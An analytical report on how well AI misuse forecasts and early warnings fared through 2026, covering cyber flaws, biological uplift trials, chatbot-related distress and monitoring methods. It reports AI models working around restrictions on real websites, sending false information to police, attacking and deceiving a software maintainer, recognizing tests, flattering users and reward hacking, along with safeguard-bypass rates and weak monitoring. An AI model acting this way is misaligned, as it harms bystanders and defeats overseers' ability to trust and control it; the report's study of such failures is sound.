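Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software flaws were recorded between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, but the same share of a doubled total means roughly 1,400 exploited flaws instead of fewer than 700. Attackers may also exploit some of the newest flaws later. The number of exploited flaws doesn't measure damage,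 though, since a single flaw in a widely used program can matter more than hundreds of others.

The UK government expected defense to lag behind attack in the short term, because finding and repairing flaws might require much better AI than existed in 2023. AI did become good enough at finding flaws, but repairs have been slower. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found with AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4 percent were fixed. Some of the others may have unrecorded fixes. The delay seems to come more from overworked maintainers, a cause the government did not give, than from the AI.

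No epidemic like the one in the 2018 story appears to have happened so far. The conditions for one exist, including millions of old devices that no longer receive updates, and the 2018 account of who would be most exposed still looks right.

### Biological weapons

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates three questions about misuse that people often conflate: whether a system can do the harmful task at all, how well it does it compared with what a bad actor could use instead, and whether anyone actually uses it that way. Fraud with imitated voices passes all three tests. An AI-assisted biological attack is at least partly feasible, but no case is publicly known, so most of the argument is about how well AI would perform compared with an attacker's other options.

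The UK government noted in 2023 that studies had not yet compared AI with a web search, so nobody knew what AI added. Several teams have since made the comparison. In an exercise RAND published in 2024, groups drew up plans for an attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. In 2025 Anthropic gave small groups two days to draft part of such a plan. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet.

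*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a larger trial in a real laboratory. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to work either with language models or with the internet alone. Four people in the language model group (about 5 percent) and five in the internet group (about 7 percent) finished the core series of tasks, so the trial can rule out a very large benefit from the models but not a moderate one. Better models have since replaced the mid-2025 ones used in the trial.

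These results agree with the earlier judgment that AI would help with reading and planning well before it helped with hands-on laboratory work. They don't show whether the danger is large, because an attacker may have more time, skill or persistence than a volunteer.

The lack of an attack tells us even less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that serious attempts happen on average once a decade, and that AI doubles the rate. The chance of three years without an attempt is then

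e^(−0.3) ≈ 74% without AI, and e^(−0.6) ≈ 55% with it

Three quiet years are only about 1.35 times as likely if AI has no effect as if it doubles the danger. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance of no effect at 57 percent. Fraud produces thousands of cases a week, so a doubling would show up almost at once if anyone were counting them properly.

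### Chatbots and people in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Most of them may have been unwell before they used ChatGPT, so the figures don't show how many people it has harmed.

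Some families say OpenAI's chatbot harmed their relatives. In October 2026 eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following an earlier suit by Florida. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted suicide or failed to discourage it (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. These are allegations, but several psychiatrists have also published accounts of patients whose delusions grew during long conversations with a chatbot that kept agreeing with them.

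This belongs in the comparison because it is the best candidate for a serious harm that the forecasters missed. It is not misuse as defined here, since usually nobody intends harm.

Some people foresaw that chatbots might cause delusions. In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in a *Schizophrenia Bulletin* editorial whether they would do so in people prone to psychosis. He thought this plausible because talking to a chatbot feels so much like talking to a person, even though the user knows it isn't. Two years later he wrote that his guess seemed to be coming true.

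The UK government also came close. Its officials wrote that AI systems had nudged users towards harmful actions, and that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, could promote views that lead to harmful behavior. They also described a companion chatbot whose user claimed to be "happily retired from human relationships". But they put the first two points under misinformation, and used the companion as evidence that a future AI system might manipulate people to gain influence. They did not say whether a lonely teenager should have such a chatbot.

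Chatbot-related distress therefore wasn't strictly an unknown unknown, because at least one specialist had described it in print before most of the known cases. It was closer to an unknown known, since the companies could have learned of the risk by asking psychiatrists what might go wrong.

### What 460,000 model cards say about risk

The four documents come from people whose job was to think about danger, whereas *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, examines what ordinary developers write. Developers who publish a model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, can attach a "model card" that describes it. Rao and her coauthors collected 461,181 cards from July 2024 and found that only 14 percent had a section on risks. Most of those sections were unfilled templates. Only 9,668 cards, about 2 percent of the total, listed any risks, whether original or copied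 from another card.

They then used GPT-4o to extract and categorise the risks. They compared these with 967 risks that an MIT team had collected from 43 lists, mostly written by researchers, and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile from news reports.

| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Malicious use** | 4% | 17% | over 22% |
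| **Misinformation** | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| **Privacy and security** | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| **Overreliance and loss of agency** | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| **Social, economic and environmental harm** | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15 percent of the incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both neglected such harms, probably because these harms depend on how people choose to use a model, which is hard to anticipate.

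The conclusion is convincing when applied to developers. In a typical model card, they warn that the model may be biased or may fail on texts longer than 128 tokens. The entry for one video-generating model lists only that it "outputs realistic faces". Realistic faces could lead to almost any of the crimes above, and the entry gives nobody a way to prevent them.

It is weaker for researchers, whose share for malicious use is only about five points below the share of incidents. Part of that gap may come from how GPT-4o sorted the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested it on the MIT list, it put 32 of the 967 risks (about 3 percent) under malicious use where the human coders had chosen another category. It may have inflated the malicious share of incidents in the same way, although its mistakes in the other direction would offset some of this. Rao and colleagues say that many of the disputed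 risks fit both categories.

The percentages also measure different things. A researcher needs to write "fraud" only once for a list to include it, while every newsworthy fraud adds another incident, so even a perfect list of harms would not match the percentages in the news. A government wants to know whether a harm is on the list and how seriously the list treats it. The experts did well on fraud by that test, since three of the four dated documents treat it as a leading danger.

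The row on overreliance supports the opposite conclusion. When the incident data ended in January 2025, researchers seemed to worry about overreliance more than three times as much as events justified. Most of the lawsuits and clinical reports about chatbots came later. An analyst who had used the table to decide which worries to drop would have dropped overreliance just before it became a national issue.

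### Why it is hard to keep score

Successful prevention can make a true warning look false. In the month before the 2024 US presidential election, ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the candidates, by OpenAI's count. In February of that year, soon after the New Hampshire calls, American regulators ruled that robocalls with AI-generated voices were illegal without the recipient's consent. These measures may have prevented widespread deception, or most of the requests may have been jokes and there was no widespread deception to prevent. The number of fakes that reached voters is consistent with either explanation. A forecaster whose prediction fails can always claim that the warning prevented the harm, so the claim is credible only if there is evidence that a particular measure blocked attempts at deception.

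Incident databases have a different weakness because they depend on news coverage. Reporters cover a deepfake of a congressman more readily than a pensioner's loss of $800, and events more readily than slow changes such as falling wages. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this bias. The number of incidents can also rise because editors have become interested in AI. Secret misuse hardly appears at all, and clumsy criminals are probably overrepresented. Goldstein and Sastry warn that the cases investigators see are a skewed sample of behavior that people try to hide.

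These predictions are hard to judge mainly because they are vague. Brundage and colleagues expected attacks to become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace, but gave no numbers, so a single good example can seem to confirm each prediction. The London ranking gives no probabilities or dates for particular crimes. Such vagueness was reasonable for people who wanted to encourage precautions and who said they were not making definitive forecasts. But it means their successes are not strong evidence of foresight.

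A newer survey is easier to check. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the judgments of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. On average they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. Catastrophic means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10 percent chance and they were independent, the chance that none would happen is

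0.9¹⁸ ≈ 15%

A quiet 2030 would therefore count against the experts, though not decisively. The risks are probably not independent, since one very capable and badly controlled model could cause several of them, and this makes it more likely that none occurs. The definition of catastrophe also includes intangible harms such as the collapse of democratic norms, and people will disagree about whether that has happened. If governments take new precautions, the experts can fairly say that the condition attached to their forecasts no longer holds.

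### A record that would settle more

A better record would begin with predictions that could be proved wrong. A forecaster might write that by the end of 2028 investigators will find imitated voices or video in at least 10 percent of British payment frauds above £10,000, instead of writing that "AI will make fraud more effective". The police could test this prediction by examining a random sample of 1,000 such frauds. If they found AI imitation in 100 of them, the true share would probably lie between 8 and 12 percent. This would be a modest project for a national police force, and we would learn more about AI and fraud from it than from news reports, however many there were.

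The investigators would miss cases in which the AI left no trace. They could estimate how many they miss by hiding some known AI fakes among the recordings they examine and counting how many they catch. AI companies could also check their logs, under suitable privacy rules, for accounts that the police have linked to a fraud.

To learn whether prevention works, researchers need a comparison group without the protection. Suppose a bank starts calling customers back to confirm large transfers, and does this in one region six months before the others. If fraud falls only in that region, the calls probably caused the fall, and the bank can use the other regions to estimate what would have happened without them. AI companies that block requests could also publish how many came from accounts with other signs of criminal use, which would help distinguish real attempts from jokes.

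Someone should also keep a record of the predictions that failed. People remember the fake video calls predicted in the 2018 paper but forget the cleaning robot with the bomb. Without the failures, nobody can calculate how often warnings of this kind come true, which is what an official assessing the next one would most want to know.

Biological attacks will never provide a large enough sample to draw conclusions from. A useful record would consist of controlled trials, repeated with each new generation of models, and attempts that failed or were stopped, such as suspicious orders that suppliers of synthetic DNA refused. Suppliers and police forces already hold much of the information on such attempts, but they have little reason to share it.

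## Have warnings come early enough to act on?

Early warning works only if there is enough time to notice a sign and respond before harm occurs. Five cases from 2026 have timelines clear enough to check this. In three, people found a danger before any known attack. In the other two, an AI system had already done something its operators did not want.

| Case | First sign | Who was told | Response | In time? |
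|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos Preview** | Developer's tests, by April | Partner companies, US officials, software maintainers | Restricted access and a search for flaws | For some large companies; doubtful for most open-source software |
| **PHP flaws** | AI-assisted audits, by October | PHP's developers | Emergency fixes; some sites limited access | Apparently, by a few days |
| **Weaknesses in cryptography** | Tests of unreleased models, by December | US government | Secrecy about methods, faster move to new standards | Too early to tell |
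| **Actions on real websites** | July, in one case | The site's owners, about two months later | Developer cut off internet access in its tests | No, but little harm |
| **UK test incident** | July | The model's developer; the public in October | Investigation and repeat experiments | No, but no harm |

### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but gave access only to selected technology and security firms, under a program called Project Glasswing. The company feared that the model would make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. The software developer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026), noting that the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser and that the industry needed time to prepare.

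The danger had been visible for a while. Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding software flaws, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The company did not expect its warning to allow enough time for a full repair. In its April announcement, quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI Platforms*, it said that defending the world's computer systems might take years, while AI would probably advance a great deal within months.

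Large companies used the time well. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Repairs have been slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws it has found there shows few repairs, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

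| | September 8 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Findings** | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| **Listed publicly** | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| **Marked as fixed** | 202 | 217 |
| **Marked as duplicates** | 2 | 1,670 |

Fifteen fixes in eight weeks is very few, but the true number is probably higher. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the VulnCheck analysis, had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marked as fixed. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported confirmed patches for 629 of 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, or 12 percent, compared with roughly 4 percent in the ledger. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing* on the German site KIberblick, pointed out that the ledger also leaves out whatever companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. So nobody outside these companies can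 measure the most successful part of the project. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they could not check.

Even on the better figure, about seven in eight of the known open-source flaws had no confirmed fix almost eight months after the warning. Much of the delay comes before anyone starts on a repair. In October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws from six months of scanning, and its staff had reviewed about 6,000. At that pace, reviewing the rest would take nearly two more years, and the scans were adding candidates faster than people could check them.

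Anthropic has since started to send unreviewed findings to maintainers who ask for them. This saves its staff time but leaves the reviewing to the maintainers. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 such reports by early November. They rejected 19 and rated the other six as low in severity. Curl may not be typical, but false alarms leave volunteers less time to work on real flaws.

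Attackers have used only two of the 442 flaws, which leads Garrity to suspect that the danger was exaggerated. If they had used these flaws at the rate for all recorded flaws, about 1.4 percent, we would expect six. Chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in 20, so the difference is suggestive at most. A successful warning could also explain the low number, since a flaw that defenders find first should be less useful to attackers. We therefore cannot tell from the number whether Anthropic's alarm was false or timely.

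### How long until attackers have the same tools

Restricting a model helps only until attackers can get a similar one elsewhere. The most obvious source is an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

In September the Chinese company Z.ai had such a model, GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model was, like Mythos Preview, strong at building complete attacks on software without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The security firm Irregular's results were less dramatic. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed three of the firm's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once,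 more than any open model before it but still behind the leading closed models.

Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders a head start of somewhat over five months, or longer if GLM-5.3 was not quite its equal. This is close to researchers' measurements of the general lag between closed and open models. Britain's AI Security Institute describes the lag as preparation time for defenders in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made its own comparison in July, and Epoch AI lists several in *Open-weight models*. The latest estimate is from the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, whose *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days that open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

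| Estimate | Abilities compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| **Epoch AI, October 2025** | General | About 3 months |
| **Epoch AI, May 2026** | General | 4 months |
| **CAISI, July 2026** | General | About 6 months |
| **CAISI, July 2026** | Cyber | About 4 months |
| **AISI, summer 2026** | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| **Epoch AI, October 2026** | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| **Raschka, December 2026** | General | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon's Ergo |

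The choice of test explains some of the spread. On short exercises in particular skills, AISI found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, matched closed models four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, but the result fits the pattern in capability forecasts, where AI has done less well at long, messy tasks than at tidy ones. The simulated network also lacked the defenders that real networks have.

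Public benchmarks may make open models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones, possibly because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. If so, defenders may have a little more time than most of the table suggests.

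For cyberattacks, four to seven months is a reasonable planning figure for how long open models take to match closed ones, but it isn't a guaranteed minimum. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by its tests the lag has shrunk. It also cautioned that its result could not predict how soon open models would reproduce the unusually large jumps of April 2026. An attacker who can trick a closed model, as the group that misused Claude Code did in 2025, doesn't have to wait for an open one.

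A single flaw can go from discovery to repair within four months. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (November 2026) gives maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before the company publishes a serious flaw, starting in January 2027. Anthropic explains that the 90-day period assumed nobody else would find the same flaw in the meantime, and that different models now increasingly find the same ones. The duplicates in its ledger are consistent with this, though some may come from its own scans finding a flaw twice. The shorter deadline will put pressure on slow maintainers, but it will also leave users exposed sooner if a maintainer has nobody free to write the fix. Anthropic allows extra time for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure.

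Publishing a fix can help attackers, who can study the changed code to work out what was wrong with the old version. Firefox's developers publish the code of their repairs before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn such repairs into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The time between publishing a fix and installing it used to be fairly safe because few people had the skill to exploit it, but now anyone with about $1,000 can do it.

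### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The most public example of this window came in October, with two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use. Security researchers found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models and reported them to PHP's developers, who shipped emergency fixes on October 21, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked before most sites could update. Many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before sites installed the fixes, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

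SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) that by October 26 attackers had broken into decoy servers a researcher had left vulnerable, but that there were no reports of mass exploitation. Sites that updated within a day or two were therefore probably safe, but taking the usual few weeks meant risking an attack before the update.

The flaws were part of a wave of serious disclosures that some people called "Black October". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has doubted in the past that open models add much to cyber risk. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mentions a Wall Street Journal report that emergency responders were strained, and takes it as a sign that the system was working. He has a point, since they were busy with repairs rather than a catastrophe. But a system that needs all its staff for one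 emergency may not be able to handle two at once, and AI-assisted audits can produce a second at any time.

PHP's case also shows the value of being able to respond before a fix is available. The BBC did not need to understand the flaw to limit access to its site. Such measures are crude and can't last long, but an organization can prepare them before it knows which flaw will require them. They shorten the response from weeks to hours.

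### Weaknesses in cryptography

The year's earliest warning, relative to any known attack, was about cryptography. In early December, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their techniques. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected.

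On December 2 the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those standards. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to make their own move in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

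Detection went about as well as it could have. The people best placed to understand the problem found it and told a government, and no attacker is known to have found it first. Whether there is enough time depends on the response, which has barely begun. Two rich technology companies expect to need up to seven months. A town council with 20-year-old equipment will probably need much longer, and some old devices may have to be replaced.

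It is hard to say when attackers will catch up. The four to seven months above are counted from the release of a closed model, and these models had not been released. An open model might take longer to reach their level, or someone might find the same weaknesses in another way. Two companies found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could.

Secrecy about the methods presumably delays attackers, but it slows some defenders too. An engineer who doesn't know which algorithm is weak cannot replace that one first and has to treat everything old as suspect. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, secrecy gives defenders limited time, and its value depends on how many systems they can change over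 before others make the same discoveries. For confidential messages, even a prompt change may come too late, since someone could be recording encrypted traffic now to read later.

### When the model had already acted

People found flaws in software and cryptography while looking for them. Detection was much slower when AI systems acted on the open internet in ways their operators had not intended.

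On October 9 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, mostly by working around a restriction when they should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

In one of these cases, in July, a model sent false information to a police department's website, and the police treated it as spam. They later called the two-month delay before Anthropic detected and reported it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times's *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). The police had the evidence from the first day but could not tell that it came from an AI company's test. Anthropic could have told them from its logs, but apparently nobody had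 looked. The delay was much longer than the few days between the PHP fixes and the first known attacks.

Also in July, a model under test at AISI took hostile action against a real software project and tried to deceive the person who maintained it. The institute had enabled internet access and disabled the model's cyber safeguards. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. When the institute's researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer models from the same developer attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. As AI systems get better at recognizing tests, good behavior in a test becomes weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

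Both incidents look different if they are treated as near misses. An official worried about AI agents causing serious damage on their own has now seen several small cases, in time to demand better logs and closed test environments. Anthropic's decision to cut off internet access is the kind of response advocates of incident reporting hope for, but it came after about two months in which other tests could have gone wrong in the same way. The delay was tolerable because the damage happened to be slight.

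### METR's doubts about detection

METR looked into whether Anthropic would notice if its models became more dangerous. In October it published a *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of their training or the company's safeguards.

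METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought. The two-month delay also suggests weak monitoring, though it concerned a minor incident and METR was judging the chance of a catastrophe.

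How often the methods would detect a rise in risk matters more than the agreement about the current level of risk. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the risk has risen since the last report, and the methods never raise a false alarm. If they would catch a rise nine times out of ten, a report that finds no rise should lower the official's estimate to about 1 percent. If they would catch it only half the time, the same report should lower it to about 5 percent. An official who doesn't know the detection rate can't tell which estimate is right.

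METR gave the model's limited capability as its reason for agreeing with Anthropic. That reason weakens with each stronger model, so the same judgment would have to rely more on the monitoring that METR distrusts.

### Fixing what people find

The 2026 cases suggest that companies detect problems well when they search for a definite kind of problem and can confirm it automatically, but poorly when they would have to notice something odd in the logs of thousands of routine tests. For software, more warnings would add little unless maintainers got more help, because thousands of flaws that have already been found remain unrepaired. Paying people to check reports, write fixes and install them would speed up the response, whichever model found the flaw.

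However, the cases are a biased sample, because each became public only when a developer, researcher or institute noticed something and said so. The list leaves out any signs that everybody missed and any warnings that companies kept to themselves. Like Easterly's list of ignored warnings, it also omits most of the false alarms.

Anthropic could test the Mythos restriction directly by taking 500 flaws that the model found in April and keeping the list secret. Independent testers would then give each new open-weight model the April version of the same software and record when it first finds each flaw. If a fix had reached most users before that date, the warning came in time for that flaw. The restriction would look like a clear success if this were true of 450 flaws, while a result of 50 would mean the head start was mostly wasted. The testers would have to exclude models that had seen the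 published fixes in training, because those models could recall the flaws instead of discovering them. The result would be too optimistic for attackers who already have other tools.

For incidents, developers could publish the separate dates that Hoefer wants them to record, so that outsiders can see how long detection took. They could also let outsiders plant harmless examples of forbidden behavior in the logs without telling the monitors. If the monitors found 45 of 50 planted cases, their true detection rate for cases like those would probably be between 78 and 97 percent, which is the kind of estimate METR would have needed. The outsiders should also time each detection, because finding every case after two months would be little help against an agent that can do its damage in an afternoon.

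## Can early warning catch a harm nobody has described?

An outsider who wants to test a company's monitors by planting forbidden behavior in its logs must first choose which behavior to plant. All the warning signs discussed so far required a similar choice. The Institute for Security and Technology watches for resistance to shutdown because its staff already worry about loss of control, and Cremer and Whittlestone's method begins with an event that people fear. Someone has to anticipate a harm before choosing an indicator of it, so early warning would depend on the foresight it is supposed to replace.

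Barnett and Thiergart argue that when developers test an AI system before release, they look only for abilities they have thought of, but criminals and AI systems can use others. For instance, a language model also trained on genetic data might spot biological threats that people miss. Barnett and Thiergart expect the problem to grow. An AI system that can teach itself new skills no longer has a fixed set of abilities to test. If AI systems take over much of AI research, human testers may not understand the results well enough to know what to look for.

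This is right about tests for particular abilities. But people can also monitor for damage, which requires a description of the damage but no threat model. A coroner who counts unexplained deaths doesn't have to guess what will kill people, only to expect that some will die, which takes little foresight.

### How doctors notice a disease without a name

In the spring of 1981 a technician at the US Centers for Disease Control noticed that doctors were ordering unusual amounts of pentamidine, a drug for a rare pneumonia. The agency was practically the only American supplier, so nearly all the orders went through one office. That June the agency published a report on five young men in Los Angeles who had caught this pneumonia although they had no known reason for a weak immune system. These were the first reported cases of AIDS. Scientists did not identify the virus until 1983.

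Doctors discovered the worst side effect of thalidomide, a sedative, in a similar way. In 1961 physicians in Germany and Australia linked the drug to missing or shortened limbs in newborns. Nobody had set up a system to look for such defects, but they were normally so rare that a few cases were enough to alarm a doctor. By then the drug had already been on sale for about four years, and it harmed more than 10,000 children.

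The painkiller Vioxx was harder to catch because it caused heart attacks, which many of its users would have had anyway. Merck sold it for five years before a controlled trial led the company to withdraw it. If a hospital expects one case of a birth defect every ten years, the probability of seeing five in one year by chance is less than one in ten million. But ten extra heart attacks in a health service that expects 1,000 a year could easily be due to chance, because the number typically varies by about 30 from year to year.

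Medicine also has the advantage of an established vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that let doctors count and compare the harms of drugs. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Speculation* that these took over a century to develop. A doctor worried that a new drug may harm the liver already knows what liver damage looks like, and mainly needs to find out how often the drug causes it.

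AI has few equivalents of a liver test. Distress that chatbots make worse resembles the Vioxx case because depression and delusions were already common before chatbots, so extra cases do not stand out. An AI harm that had a rare and distinctive effect would be much easier to notice.

### Looking without a hypothesis

An incident database could serve the same purpose as those doctors' reports. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal one for AI, modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which American pilots confidentially report mistakes and near misses. Whether such a database can catch a new harm depends partly on the reporting form. If the form offers only a list of familiar harms, people will file the first case of a new one under the nearest heading or under "other". The form therefore needs space for a free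 description, and somebody has to read those descriptions, though the biases of incident data would remain.

AI companies could also watch for unusual use, as the technician did with pentamidine. They could group conversations by subject and examine any group that suddenly appears or grows. But most new uses are harmless. A hypothetical company that handles 10 million conversations a day and flags the strangest one in 10,000 would have 1,000 to review every day. It may still miss an attacker who makes each request look ordinary, as the group that misused Claude Code did.

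Another method is to let experts try a model without a checklist. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* reports that some expert testers had said beforehand that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the automated tests and a small user trial looked good. The company had discussed sycophancy for some time but had no release test for it. Willison (2025) thought its biggest mistake was to trust the test results over the testers' judgment. That seems fair in this case, although a company that delayed a release whenever a tester felt uneasy might never release anything. Companies could record these hunches and check later how often they were right.

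*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a more systematic version. The researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated auditor then searches the replies for new kinds of misbehavior. Nobody has to invent the prompts, and the model is less likely to identify the conversation as a test. The researchers report that this audit would have revealed "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1 before release. They describe it as a new form of reward hacking, earning a high score in training in a way the developers did not intend.

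The result is encouraging, but the researchers obtained it after the release, when they already knew what the model had done. Knowing about a behavior also didn't ensure an accurate forecast of its frequency. For the later GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

Any such audit can miss rare behavior. An auditor who examines 100,000 replies has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a behavior that occurs three times in 100,000 replies. If a behavior occurs once in a million replies, the same auditor would miss it nine times out of ten, yet a service that produced a billion replies a week would have about 1,000 cases of it in that week.

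The best example so far is in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which reports that during limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks, the company saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Open-ended observation caught these failures, but someone may already have described them.

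General measures of ability need the least foresight. When Cotra saw the best model's time horizon rise sharply, she did not need to know which longer tasks AI had learned to do. But a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate, as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. A jump in general ability is a good reason to repeat the open-ended searches early, but it doesn't help anyone choose between protecting a bank and protecting a laboratory.

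### Estimating how much is still unseen

A company that searches without a hypothesis needs some way to decide when it has looked long enough. The statistician I. J. Good published a useful rule in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) gives the formula:

P(next incident is of a new kind) ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all incidents

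Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency has sorted 200 AI incidents into kinds, and that 14 kinds have occurred exactly once. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is then about 14/200, or 7 percent. This estimate comes from treating each of the 200 incidents in turn as if it had arrived last. It would have been new only if no other incident was of the same kind, which is true of 14 of them.

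The 7 percent estimate is rough. If six other kinds of incident occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95 percent range of about 2 to 12 percent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews a bound on the rule's error that shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the agency would need about 800 incidents to halve the uncertainty. Ecologists use the same counts to estimate how many species they have missed. Their formula, Chao's lower bound (mentioned in *Blind-Spot Mass*, 2026), gives an estimate of at least 14²/(2 × 6), or about 16, unseen kinds of incident. Each would be rare, since together they make up about 7 percent of incidents.

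Developers who recalculate the figure after every test may stop during a lucky streak. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) solve this problem with an imaginary gambler in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. The gambler wins a little whenever a test session shows no new kind of failure and loses more whenever one does. As long as the real chance of a new failure is above the developer's limit, the odds are against the gambler, who has at most a 5 percent chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20. If the stake does grow 20-fold, the developer can stop testing with 95 percent confidence that the chance of a new failure has fallen below the limit.

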